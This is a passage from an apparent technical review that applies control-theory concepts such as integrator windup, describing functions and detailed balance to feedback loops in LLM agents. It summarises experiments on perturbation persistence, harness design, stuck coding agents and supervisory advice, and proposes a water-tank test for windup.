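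Reducing transfer did not always improve results. When the larger Qwen model took over from the smaller one, summarising the history raised the average share of remaining tasks it completed from 23.7% to 29.9%. When the smaller model took over from the larger one, summarising cut the share from 28.6% to 14.7%. An agent's history contains useful examples as well as bad ones, so a harness that clears it after every failure could do harm.

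### How long a disturbance lasts

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) measured how long a piece of inserted text continues to affect a loop. GPT-4o-mini processed its own output for 30 steps, with no target or error signal. Append loops added each output to the earlier text, replace loops kept only the latest output, and dialogue loops added each output as a turn in a conversation. Kaplanski inserted a passage at a chosen step and later sorted the runs into clusters of similar text.

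Two undisturbed append runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, a rate called the stochastic floor. Runs disturbed with a 400-token passage ended in a different cluster from their undisturbed counterparts about 67% of the time, so only about 32 percentage points are attributable to the passage. The 35% floor applies to this model, loop and clustering method, and has to be measured separately for other agents.

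Kaplanski counted a displacement as lasting if the run left its starting cluster at the insertion and was still outside it at the end. When the append loop kept only its most recent 12,000 characters, a 400-token passage caused lasting displacement in about 36% of runs, although the harness usually dropped the passage within 10 to 15 steps. When the loop kept everything, the rate was about 50% for 400 tokens and 75% to 80% for 1,500 or more. The longer memory therefore added roughly 14 percentage points at 400 tokens. The larger gap between 36% and 80% also reflects the longer passages. None of these rates is corrected for moves that would have happened by chance.

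One result counts against treating context as a simple sum, which would give repeated text full weight. In the full-history loop, large insertions of varied passages caused lasting displacement in 74% to 79% of runs, but insertions that repeated the same text did so in only 54% to 58%.

In replace loops, almost every insertion seemed to move the run, mostly because the inserted text overwrote the loop's entire state. When the model read the inserted text but its own output still became the next state, only 12% to 32% of runs changed cluster. Experimenters who edit an agent's memory also have to distinguish what the harness wrote from how the model responded.

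These loops have no setpoint and no limit on the action, so they cannot show windup. They do suggest that, in a test for windup where the harness keeps only the last ten steps, an effect stored in the transcript should stop growing once a block has lasted more than ten steps.

### Accumulators that researchers built

Some systems built around language models contain an explicitly programmed integrator. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) uses a controller that keeps a running sum of errors to steer a diffusion language model, which produces text by gradually removing noise. The controller guards against windup with ordinary conditional integration, although a diffusion language model is an unusual plant.

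Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, gave an agent a numerical mood, which a program stored outside the model and described in each prompt. The mood changed by

change(t+1) = μ × change(t) + (1 − μ) × (latest estimate − mood(t)),

where μ sets the inertia and the latest estimate comes from the wording of the current turn. A fixed conversation of 25 turns became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. With μ at 0 or 0.8, the mood became positive again in all five runs, although it fell further and overshot more at 0.8. With μ at 0.95, it did not recover in any of the five.

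The slow recovery follows largely from the equation. If the estimate stays constant, the mood oscillates around it with a period of about 14 turns when μ is 0.8. When μ is 0.95, the period is about 28 turns, longer than the whole conversation. Integrator windup also requires an action to be at its limit, and none was. The experiment shows that a designer can add inertia to an agent, but not that the language model had any of its own.

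Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, found what looked like a stronger case by running five transcripts of coding agents through monitoring software that estimated how frustrated a human developer would be. In every transcript, the frustration score passed the alarm threshold between the 12th and 21st action and stayed above it until the end. The first version of the paper attributed this to the agents showing no sign of recovery.

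A correction traced the result to the software. The code meant to reduce the score over time never ran, and none of the program's eight rules could lower frustration, although the transcripts contained language that suggested recovery on about a tenth of the steps. A test for windup should therefore measure the agent's actions rather than a score that can only rise.

### A direct test

A direct test of windup would hold an agent's action at its limit for different lengths of time, release it, and compare the recoveries. The test could use a simulated water tank with a target level of 100 units and a starting level of 90. At each step, the agent reads the level and requests a flow in or out, and the pump delivers at most 5 units in either direction. The flow changes the level immediately, because a delay would itself cause overshoot.

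For the first 0, 5, 10 or 20 steps, the harness holds the level at 90 by simulating a leak that cancels whatever the pump delivers. Every run has the same error when the leak stops, so the runs differ only in how long the agent was blocked. An agent that requests less than 5 during the leak is no longer at its limit. The experimenter should report such runs separately but also keep them in the main comparison, because excluding them could bias it.

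A conventional controller shows the pattern to look for. Suppose it requests 0.5 times the current error plus 0.1 times the sum of all errors so far, including the current one. The table gives the largest overshoot, in units, for this controller, for a version whose sum keeps 90% of its value from step to step, and for a version without a sum.

| Controller | No block | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
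|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sum | 2.3 | 9.4 | 16.0 | 26.5 |
| Leaky sum | 1.7 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| No sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The increase in overshoot from left to right indicates windup, rather than overshoot alone, because the first two controllers overshoot a little even without a block. With the leaky sum, the overshoot could not exceed about 10 units, however long the block lasted.

In half of the runs, the harness should move the level to 110 at release, so the right response is to drain the tank. After 10 or 20 blocked steps, the controller with the pure sum would still command more water. An agent that had only concluded that the pump was weak would correctly command drainage, but too much of it.

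The harness saves the transcript at the release and continues from five versions of it:

1. the full transcript;
2. the same transcript with small past errors, some positive and some negative, in place of the constant error of 10;
3. the same transcript with the original errors but varied past requests;
4. irrelevant text of the same length, plus the current state;
5. the current state alone.

The second and third versions separate windup from copying, because a sum of errors depends on what the agent read and copying depends on its earlier actions.

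| Explanation | Effect of a longer block | First request if the level is 110 | Change that should remove the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windup | more overshoot, perhaps levelling off | too little drainage, or more water | smaller past errors, or no history |
| Copying | more repetition of the old request | more water | varied past requests, or no history |
| Slow adaptation | more overshoot while the agent relearns the pump's strength | too much drainage | a message that the leak has stopped |
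| Long-context decline | larger mistakes in both directions | no consistent direction | a shorter context; irrelevant text should not help |

The message about the leak is the weakest of these checks, because a language model might also discard an accumulated error once it is told the cause. The direction of the first request is stronger evidence.

Five versions at each of three block lengths, plus one condition without a block, make 16 conditions, and two levels at release bring the total to 32 combinations. Fifty runs of each make 1,600. If the overshoot varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 units, the difference between two combinations has a standard error of 1 unit, which is small enough to detect the leaky sum's increase of 7.6 units between no block and 20 steps. Pairs of identical runs would measure the stochastic floor. The experimenter should also test models with and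 without reasoning, because Sinha and colleagues found a difference between them.

If overshoot grows with the length of the block and shrinks when the harness changes only the past errors, the usual remedies for windup are worth trying. The simplest would be to leave blocked steps out of the transcript, which is the equivalent of conditional integration.

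## Where linear models of a text policy fail

A single gain can describe an agent only if its text policy, the rule that turns what the model reads into its next action, is roughly linear. The controllers in the water-tank test are linear apart from the pump's limit, but language models may not be. In the draft experiments, some models ignored small gaps, and one cut surpluses more strongly than it filled shortfalls. Some nonlinearities only make a fitted gain less accurate, but others cause oscillations that no constant gain would predict.

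### Testing the assumptions

A system is linear and time-invariant if doubling the input doubles the response, the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each alone, and the rule relating input to response stays the same from step to step. For an agent with random output, these conditions apply to the average response.

To test scaling, an experimenter can keep the draft fixed and tell the agent it is 0, 20 or 40 words short. If the agent is linear, the average edit at 40, minus twice the average at 20, plus the average at 0, is zero. Including the edit at 0 removes any constant habit, such as always adding five words. The test needs many replies at each gap. If single edits have a standard deviation of 20 words, 25 replies per gap leave a standard error of about 10 words on the result, and 400 replies leave about 2.4. Reported surpluses need a separate test, because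 an agent can be linear in only one direction.

A test of whether the effects of two inputs add compares an agent's responses in four versions of the same state: with neither input, with each input alone, and with both. In an extreme case from *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to estimate a hidden bit, 0 or 1. One clue was the result of an unrelated coin toss, and the other told the model whether the coin and the bit matched. Either clue alone left the model at even odds, but together they provided 0.62 nats of information out of a possible 0.69. The model was reasoning correctly, yet no sum of its two separate responses could give that result, so an agent that combines evidence well will often fail this test.

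To test for time-invariance, the experimenter can insert 50 surplus words at the second round in some runs and at the twelfth in others. If the agent is time-invariant, its response to the later insertion will start later but have the same shape. An agent that reads its whole transcript is the least likely to pass, because its input grows every round. An agent that sees only its latest answer, as in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, should pass on any one question.

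### How the failures look in data

| Departure | Sign of it in the data |
|---|---|
| Dead zone | no response to small errors; runs stop short of the target |
| Limit | the response levels off as the error grows |
| Threshold | a tiny change in the input switches the action |
| Discrete outputs | the same few actions recur; the size of a cycle does not depend on the starting error |
| Wording | the same numbers in another format get another response |
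| Growing context | the same error gets different responses early and late in a run |

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, measured thresholds and the effect of wording. They placed 17 simulated agents on a circle. At each step, every agent read a description of the others' positions relative to its own and chose to advance, stay or move back. When the others formed two equal groups on opposite sides, GPT-5.4 mini mostly stayed if it read a short numerical summary. An excess of 2% on one side, the smallest they tested, made it move.

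Another test used 48 frozen states from running populations, each described in three ways: as the numerical summary and as two histograms with the same values but different labels. On a scale from 0 (identical action probabilities) to 1 (no overlap), GPT's responses to the same state differed by 0.34 on average between descriptions, compared with 0.09 between repeated measurements of one description. Responses to the two histograms differed by 0.29, although the histograms contained the same information. Adding irrelevant text to the summary without changing its numbers shifted the responses by 0.41.

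These differences changed how whole populations behaved. When their actions drew them together, GPT agents gathered at one point on the circle in all 12 runs with the summary and in none with the histograms. When each action moved an agent further, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents gathered in all six runs with either histogram and in none with the summary.

Extra material in the input can have a similar effect on revision. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them when working alone and 100 when its input also included material written by another model.

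### A gain that depends on the size of the swing

Engineers can still use much of linear theory for a nonlinear controller if they let its gain vary with the size of the error's swings. Suppose the error swings as a sine wave with amplitude A, and the controller answers an error e with an action of size f(e) towards the target. The action repeats at the same frequency but is not a sine wave. The describing function keeps only the sine-wave part at that frequency and divides its amplitude by A. For a rule without memory that treats positive and negative errors alike,

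N(A) = (2/A) × the average of f(A sin φ) sin φ over one cycle.

An experimenter could calculate this from a measured response curve. Arnold Tustin's linear description of gunners rested on the same idea.

The on/off controller is the simplest case. It always acts with the same strength M, and only the direction depends on the error. The average of M |sin φ| over a cycle is 2M/π, so

N(A) = 4M/(πA),

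a result that both MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems with Nonlinear Functions* (2010) and LTH's *Describing function analysis* derive. The gain is very high for small swings and falls as they grow.

Take an agent that reads "too long" or "too short" and then deletes or adds 20 words, whatever the size of the gap. Its reports are two edits old. With that delay, a linear loop reaches its stability limit at a gain of 0.618 and swings once every 10 edits. Swings with a gain above 0.618 grow, which raises A and lowers the gain. Swings with a gain below 0.618 shrink, which raises the gain again. The loop should therefore keep swinging at the amplitude where

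4 × 20/(πA) = 0.618,

which gives A = 41 words.

Following the agent edit by edit confirms the cycle. The draft's error runs through 10, 30, 50, 30, 10, −10, −30, −50, −30, −10 and back to 10, a period of exactly 10 edits. The swing is 50 words rather than the estimated 41 because the method approximates the triangular path by a sine wave.

The on/off agent settles into swings of the same height whether the draft starts 100 or 500 words too long, whereas in a linear loop at its stability limit, doubling the starting error doubles the swings. Reporting only half of each gap corrects excessive gain in a linear loop, but it doesn't change the on/off agent's cycle because the direction of the gap stays the same. Applying only half of each edit would halve the swing. Shortening the delay to one edit would instead reduce the swing from 50 words to 30.

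A limit on the size of edits leaves the agent's gain constant for small errors and lowers it only when swings reach the limit. In one of MIT OpenCourseWare's examples, an on/off controller cycles, while a controller with a limit settles on the same plant.

The method is approximate, and a dead zone shows how it can fail. If the on/off agent ignores errors smaller than D, its gain becomes

N(A) = (4M/(πA)) × √(1 − D²/A²)

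for swings larger than D, and can never exceed 2M/(πD). With M = 20 and a delay of two edits, a dead zone of more than 21 words keeps the gain below 0.618, so the method predicts no cycle. But with D = 25, a draft that has been 50 words too long goes 50, 30, 10, −10, −30, −30, −30, −10, 10, 30, 30, 30, and continues to swing between 30 over and 30 short.

LTH warns that the describing function method can miss real cycles, predict cycles that do not exist, and give the wrong size or period. In one of its simulations, the predicted period was 17.3 and the actual period was 22. According to *Describing Functions and Phase Response Curves of Excitable Systems* (2025), the approximation is reliable only when the rest of the loop strongly filters out the faster components of the action. A draft that accumulates edits does some of this filtering. For a loop that moves in steps, *Oscillations in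 Nonlinear Sampled-Data Systems* restricts the theory to cycles that last a whole number of steps. The describing function is therefore a quick way to find a suspected cycle, but a simulation of the fitted rule should then confirm it.

### False and hidden oscillation

Chance alone can look like oscillation. Suppose a model answers a question afresh in every round, with no influence from earlier rounds, and is right 70% of the time. It goes from right to wrong in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of pairs of consecutive rounds and from wrong to right in another 21%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls these harmful and helpful flips. Together they occur 42% of the time, or about three times in eight rounds, although the process has no dynamics. They cancel on average, so accuracy stays at 70%.

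In the two-state model of self-correction, once accuracy has settled at p, the share of rounds with a change is

2p(1 − p) × (c + i),

where c is the error-correction rate and i the error-introduction rate. Independent answers have c + i = 1. A real tendency to alternate pushes the share above 2p(1 − p), and a tendency to keep the same answer pushes it below.

Evaluators have to calculate the chance baseline separately for each question. If a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 50% on the rest, its average accuracy is again 70%, but independent answers would change in only 34% of rounds. An evaluator who observed changes in 40% of rounds and compared that with the 42% baseline calculated from average accuracy would miss a tendency to alternate.

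Draft lengths can mislead in the same way. Suppose a model ignores the reported gap and rewrites the text from scratch each time, to a length that varies randomly around the target. Two thirds of the drafts will be longer than both neighbours or shorter than both, which looks like a correction that keeps overshooting. A regression of edits on errors will also give a gain of 1, because an unusually long draft tends to be followed by a shorter one. Removing the word count from the checker's message would show that the model wasn't using it, since the lengths would vary just as before.

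Averaging can also hide a real oscillation. If ten copies of the on/off agent start at the ten different points of its cycle, their average error is zero at every edit, even though each draft swings by 50 words. The experimenter should therefore average the runs' power spectra instead of their errors. A power spectrum shows how much of the variation occurs at each frequency, and it does not depend on where in its cycle a run starts. Because a cycle takes ten edits, a run of eight revisions is too short, while a run of forty covers four cycles.

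Shuffling the order of the values within each run gives a chance baseline for the spectrum. This removes slow random drift as well as oscillation, so a stricter baseline would use simulated noise that is as persistent from one step to the next as the agent's. Another check is to repeat runs from the same saved state. If the starting state sets the timing of the swings, they will peak at the same steps in each run. If they don't, the swings may still be real, but they will be visible only in the spectra of individual runs. Like the stochastic floor in the memory experiments, these baselines hold only for the agent and measure that produced them.

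### A pre-registered search for linear response

A group of agents could respond smoothly to incentives even if each agent makes abrupt choices, because the group's average can change gradually as more members switch. Qian tested this idea in an experiment with predictions and decision rules published in advance. In each run, 20 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions. Position 0, the target, paid a bonus γ. Position 12 paid a reward of 12g, and the reward fell off on either side of it. Agents also earned a small bonus for sitting with their neighbours. The theory predicted that

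average distance from the target ∝ V g/γ,

where V is the variance of the agents' positions. The prediction applies only if the agents stay spread out, so the plan required V to be at least 5.31.

Three attempts failed to reach that range, each for a different reason.

| Agents | Positions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| model with 1.5 billion parameters | 8 | the usable range of rewards was too narrow for any effect to stand out from noise |
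| the same model | 16 | agents stayed scattered as if at random, whatever the rewards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | agents crowded together; V never exceeded 4.85 and was usually 0 |

The Opus agents' response to the bonus was a single step. In the three conditions where the bonus at the target exceeded the top reward elsewhere, all 20 agents sat on the target in all eight runs. In the other six conditions, most runs ended on or near the reward peak. Close to the point where the bonus equals the top reward, the outcome could depend on chance. With a bonus of 6 and a top reward of 8.4, seven runs ended between 10 and 14.6 positions from the target, and the eighth ended 0.3 away.

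Qian concludes that the experiment neither confirmed nor refuted the law, because no tested population met its conditions. The step is weaker evidence about language models in general than it might seem, because any agent that could read the payouts and picked the best-paying position would produce one. The agents could read the payouts, and the best-paying position changes abruptly when γ passes 12g. The bonus for sitting together also discouraged the spread that the theory requires. The test with a capable model used one model from one company, in small groups over 18 rounds.

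Qian also suggests that interventions on such groups either switch the outcome or do nothing. The evidence is an exploratory comparison in which raising γ from 6 to 6.5 had no clear effect, while lowering g from 0.7 to 0.2 moved all eight runs to the target. The changes differed greatly in size (8% and 71%), and only the larger one crossed the boundary. Neither result rules out a linear response in a single agent that corrects a small, measured error, such as a draft 30 words short.

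### Fitted models in new runs

A model of an agent can also pass a test on new data and then fail, if those data do not resemble what the running loop produces. For each of three ways of describing the state, Ezaki's group fitted a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts how likely GPT is to advance, stay or move back. All three surrogates predicted GPT's responses to artificial states held out of the fit. The group then checked the surrogates against states from running populations.

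In 30 of these states, the surrogate for the numerical summary predicted that agents would stay 13% of the time on average, but they never did. It had learned from perfectly balanced states, where GPT does stay, and extended that behaviour too far. On 44 new runs, a revised version predicted the agents' activity and final alignment better on average, but it did not improve predictions for every measured outcome.

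Ezaki and colleagues stopped work on the two histogram surrogates before any new runs. For one of them, every state from the running populations had the same surrogate inputs as a state in the training data. But GPT often responded inconsistently to states with matching inputs, and only about 5% of the states they examined in detail had adequate support. They could not determine whether the inputs left out something important, the samples were too small, or the model had changed between measurements.

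The surrogates were already nonlinear, so replacing a linear model with a nonlinear one does not remove this problem. A frozen-state test has to include states that the loop reaches by itself.

### Transitions instead of gains

Another class of models ignores the size of errors and describes an agent by its probabilities of moving between states. The right-or-wrong model of self-correction belongs to this class. *MarkovScale* (2026) uses the same two states and calls them a deliberately coarse abstraction.

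Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, looked for a general regularity in such transitions. Detailed balance means that, in the long run, an agent moves from state A to state B as often as from B to A:

(share of time in A) × P(A→B) = (share of time in B) × P(B→A).

It follows that any closed loop of states is equally likely in both directions. For three states,

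P(A→B) P(B→C) P(C→A) = P(A→C) P(C→B) P(B→A).

An agent with detailed balance can wander among its states but cannot keep circulating through them in one direction.

In the main test, researchers gave a model a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1 and Z = 26) and asked it for another such word. GPT-5 nano produced 645 different words in 20,000 attempts. The researchers compared the measured ratios of forward to backward transitions with the ratios that detailed balance would allow. They used randomised transitions to estimate how much agreement to expect by chance, and simulated data with detailed balance built in to estimate the most agreement to expect.

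| Agent | Correlation | Chance floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word task, GPT-5 nano | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Formula-fitting agent, several models | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Random number strings, GPT-5 nano | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Random number strings, Qwen2.5 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

Detailed balance was a fair approximation for states that were meaningful to the model, but a poor one for random strings. The fitting procedure produces some correlation even in randomised data, so the two controls make these correlations much easier to interpret.

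Detailed balance can hold even when an agent oscillates between two states, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did between "ATTITUDE" and "DISCIPLINE". With only two states, the agent must return to A before it can move from A to B again, so the condition holds automatically. The test is therefore informative only with three or more states. It could detect the on/off agent's cycle if each state included the draft's length and the direction of the last edit, because the agent would pass through those states in only one order. The approach also assumes that the current state contains everything that affects the next one. If the harness keeps the full transcript, the state has to be the whole transcript, which never repeats.

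Transition probabilities, like gains, depend on the mix of tasks. Reitich found that pooling repair and spoiling rates over all tasks could give poor predictions when the proportion of hard tasks changed, and that using separate rates for each group of tasks reduced the average error.

### When a local linear model is enough

Most industrial plants are nonlinear too, but engineers still control them with linear models. *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting* (2018) shows that standard methods can produce a useful linear model even when nonlinear effects are significant. The model is reliable only under the conditions in which the engineer obtained it, and even then its usual uncertainty bounds are unreliable.

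The on/off agent shows how much those conditions matter. If its errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and it makes edits of M words, a regression of edits on errors gives a gain of about 0.8M/σ. With edits of 20 words, the gain is 1.6 when σ is 10 words and 0.4 when σ is 40. Each is the correct slope of the best straight line for its data, and both would look precise in a long experiment. With a delay of one edit, the stability limit is a gain of 1, so the first gain predicts growing swings and the second predicts that the draft will settle. Instead, the draft's length swings by 30 words indefinitely.

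*Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) points out that nonlinear effects look very much like noise under random excitation, and recommends repeating the experiment with different random inputs to correct the faulty bounds. With an agent, the experimenter can separate nonlinear effects from noise by also repeating runs with the same test signal, because differences between those runs come from the agent's randomness. If the estimated gain varies more between different test signals than that randomness explains, the rule is nonlinear or changes over time. Closed-loop estimates need extra care. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* separates the plant's noise from its response to the test signal with a step that is exact for linear systems but only approximate for noisy nonlinear ones.

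More flexible models can predict worse than linear ones. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) compared linear models of physical systems with versions that added a small neural network. On one task, every version with a network predicted the left-out experiment worse than the linear model did. Networks trained for longer, without a penalty on their size, matched the fitting data to within the noise but missed a new experiment by 20 to 37 times the noise.

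Switched models are a compromise that uses several linear rules and estimates which one is active. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025) fitted one to the internal states of eight language models as they reasoned from sentence to sentence. A single linear rule explained about 51% of the variation in the next state, while four rules with switching explained about 68% in runs left out of the fit. The single rule's errors also fell into separate clusters, which suggests that it was averaging over several kinds of behaviour. The language models were writing out their reasoning without outside feedback, so the result is a reason to try switched models on agents but doesn't show that they work there.

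| Model | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gain or ARX | small range of errors, one message format, short or fixed history | wrong outside the range of the fit |
| Response curve with describing function | dead zones, limits, on/off actions | approximate; ignores memory unless extended |
| Markov chain | right or wrong answers, a few distinct states | ignores the size of errors |
| Switched linear model | agents that change strategy during a run | the experimenter has to infer the active rule |
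| Neural network or other flexible model | large data sets that cover the running loop | can fit noise and fail in new states |

For the draft loop, an experimenter can reasonably choose between a constant gain and more complex models by setting an operating range in advance, such as gaps of 20 to 50 words in the first four revisions, and forecasting whole runs that start inside it. A constant gain is good enough if it predicts those runs about as well as the more complex models and better than a forecast of no change. The experimenter should then publish the gain with its range, message format and history length, and measure it again when any of them changes.

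## What records of working agents show

Records of working agents include code, logs and sometimes user complaints. They can show how often agents get stuck, what it costs and what was happening at the time. They rarely show the cause, because nobody added the known disturbances that system identification requires. If two agents reverse the same edit, their logs may look identical even though one corrects too strongly and the other never received confirmation that its first edit had worked.

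*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) tracks three kinds of reversal in coding logs: the editor's undo command, a version-control command that restores one file, and one that resets every edited file. An agent can also reverse an edit by retyping the old code, so an analyst needs the contents of the files after each edit to detect reversals that use none of these commands.

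### Loops without a stop rule

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched source code instead of logs. They looked for "infinite agentic loops", in which an agent can keep calling a model or tool with no effective limit. Their program, IAL-Scan, analyses Python code without running it:

1. It translates each project into a common list of loops, model and tool calls, stored messages, exits and limits. It supports eight agent frameworks, which often create loops through settings instead of ordinary loop statements.
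2. It connects these items in a graph and finds paths that lead back to their own starting point.
3. It keeps the paths that a running agent can reach and that repeat a costly action or make the stored history grow.
4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole repeated path. A cap on an inner loop is not enough if an outer loop can restart it, and neither is an exit that depends on the model's reply.
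5. GPT-5.5 reviews the remaining candidates and discards those that the code shows to be harmless.

The first four steps produced 340 candidates from 6,549 agent repositories, and GPT-5.5 reduced them to 74. The researchers confirmed 68 of these by hand, in 47 projects. The other six had a limit that the program had not detected.

One confirmed case is in an NVIDIA virtual assistant. When the model returns an empty reply, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" and calls the model again. If the model kept returning empty replies, the loop would continue and the model's input would keep growing.

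The 47 projects make up 0.7% of the repositories, but this figure does not measure how often agents loop endlessly. IAL-Scan misses some loops, including seven that the researchers found by checking the alerts of two other methods. The researchers confirmed only that the code allows endless repetition, which may never happen in use.

A missing stop rule is a different fault from oscillation. IAL-Scan would flag a draft loop with a gain of 0.5 and no limit on revisions, even though the loop converges. It would not flag a loop with a gain of 2.5 and a limit of eight revisions, where the swings grow until the limit is reached. A limit restricts how many revisions a bad loop can make, but it does not change the gain.

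### How often agents get stuck and recover

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents in daily use at Meta. A language model classified 42,807 recorded runs and found loops in 5.2% of them. Its definition of a loop included three or more similar tool calls in a row, repeated edits to the same file, and long reasoning without progress, so the figure covers stalling as well as oscillation. Loops were more common with Claude Opus 4.5 (3.6%) than with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2.2%), although Opus followed instructions better.

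Agents often recover from errors without help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,259 recorded runs in which agents browsed websites, edited documents and spreadsheets, or moved between applications. Language models proposed the error labels, and three researchers checked them all. The agents recovered unaided from 725 of 1,403 errors. The recovery rate was 54.8% for agents that operated a computer through its screen and 32.8% in a separate set of Web tasks. The median recovery took two steps for the computer-operating agents and three in the Web tasks, but the slowest took 78.

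Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Differences in task difficulty may explain part of this gap, since agents are more likely both to recover from errors and to finish when a task is easier.

Duan and colleagues trained a program to predict, from up to five recent steps, whether an agent would recover from an error. When it predicted that an error would persist, it was right about 70% of the time. If a supervisor stepped in on each of those predictions, about three in ten interventions would be unnecessary. The researchers did not intervene in any run, so their data cannot show what help would have changed.

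The Meta study did include interventions. Its system, Wink, has a second model review each run at regular intervals and send the agent advice if it finds a problem. For runs that received advice once, a language model read the next 15 steps and classified 90.9% of the runs as recovered. That figure overstates the effect of the advice, because some of these agents would have recovered without it.

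Comparisons with a control group show a smaller benefit. Wink found misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks when it only monitored and in 15.1% when it also gave advice. In a separate 15-day trial, advice reduced the share of failed tool calls from 5.29% to 5.07% and engineer interventions per session by 4.2%.

### When correction could do harm

A supervisor that reacts to every error resembles a controller with a high gain, and it may disturb runs that would have recovered. The break-even rule for self-correction applies here too. Let r be the share of errors from which agents recover unaided, c the probability that advice rescues a run that would have stayed stuck, and i the probability that it derails one that would have recovered. Advice raises the overall recovery rate only if

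c / i > r / (1 − r).

With r at 54.8%, as in the computer-use tasks, advice must be at least 1.2 times as likely to rescue a stuck run as to derail a recovering one. Waiting two steps before giving advice lowers the required ratio to about 0.6, because at least half of the errors that resolve themselves are gone by then. Of every 100 initial errors, about 27 that will resolve themselves remain, along with 45 that will persist. But waiting is risky if the agent's next action could do lasting damage, such as deleting data.

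Late advice can cause a similar problem. Wink works in parallel with the agent, and Nanda and colleagues noticed that its advice sometimes arrived after the agent had recovered. They call such advice redundant. In a delayed feedback loop, correcting an error that no longer exists causes overshoot. Neither study measured how often advice derailed a run. An experimenter could do so by randomly giving or withholding advice each time the supervisor detects an error, then following both groups to the end of the task.

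### The same model in different harnesses

Zhang and colleagues, who describe the harness as the controller, also measured how much it affects benchmark scores. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 software-repair tasks, twice each. The minimal harness sent the model its whole history and did not retry failed tools. The improved one summarised older steps, offered fewer tools, gave clearer error messages and retried some failures. The full one added self-checks, detection of repeated actions and rollback to earlier saved states. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

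| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5 points. On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. This ratio depends heavily on the design, because the researchers chose models with nearly equal scores and deliberately built different harnesses. The models' ranking also changed between harnesses, but some of those changes reflect a difference of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts.

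These results show that the harness affects success, but not that a better harness makes the loop more stable. Each harness changed several things at once, so the scores cannot isolate the effect of faster or more accurate feedback.

Zhang and colleagues planned a separate stability test but have not run it. They would shuffle the order of retrieved passages or slightly alter the numbers that tools return, then count how often the final output changes. They would run each task 50 times with a disturbance and 50 times without, so that they could also measure how much the output varies by chance (the stochastic floor). They also proposed measuring how soon agents recover and how many steps a correction takes to reach the model, but did not calculate either from their runs.

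### Instability in token probabilities

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, looked for instability within a single answer. At each token, they calculated

I(t) = D(t) + H(t).

D(t) measures how much the model's next-token probabilities have changed since the previous token. H(t) is the entropy of those probabilities, which is high when the model spreads them over many candidates. An answer's instability score is its highest value of I(t).

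The AUC measures how well this score predicts wrong answers. It is the chance that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On 300 school mathematics problems, the AUC was between 0.66 and 0.74 for two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In larger tests that also covered factual questions and models with up to 8 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. On a test of logical reasoning, higher scores tended to accompany right answers instead.

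Timing seemed to matter too. In 100 answers by Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy was 46% when the peak came in the first quarter of the answer and 14% (only two of 14 answers) when it came in the second half.

The score seems to measure uncertainty more than instability in the engineering sense. With D(t) alone, the AUC for Llama 3.2 1B fell to about 0.52. Chen and colleagues suggest that D(t) was often near its maximum because consecutive tokens shared few likely candidates. A single peak also does not show repeated swings, and there is no setpoint to measure error against. The score might help a supervisor decide which answers to check, but it can't show whether to reduce a loop's gain or its delay.

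### Agents that undo and redo their own work

Some reports look more like oscillation. In *Composer 2 keeps reverting and reapplying code changes repeatedly*, a user of the code editor Cursor (version dated 7 April 2026) described an agent that kept undoing and redoing its edits. A support reply in the same thread confirmed the problem from the logs and said it happened because the model did not detect that its edits had already been applied.

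That explanation points to missing feedback rather than excessive gain. An earlier report, *Agent stuck in editing loop* (2026), from about 16 March, describes a simpler case in which the agent made a successful edit, assumed it had failed and repeated it, filling the file with duplicates. A heater with a stuck thermometer would similarly keep heating whatever the room's real temperature. A lower gain would slow the build-up but not stop it.

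Missing feedback explains why the Composer 2 agent reapplied its edits, but not why it reverted them. The agent may instead have been copying from the transcript. Support suggested starting a new chat or switching models, and a new chat could help in either case. Sending the agent the file's current contents after every edit, while keeping the transcript, would help distinguish the two explanations.

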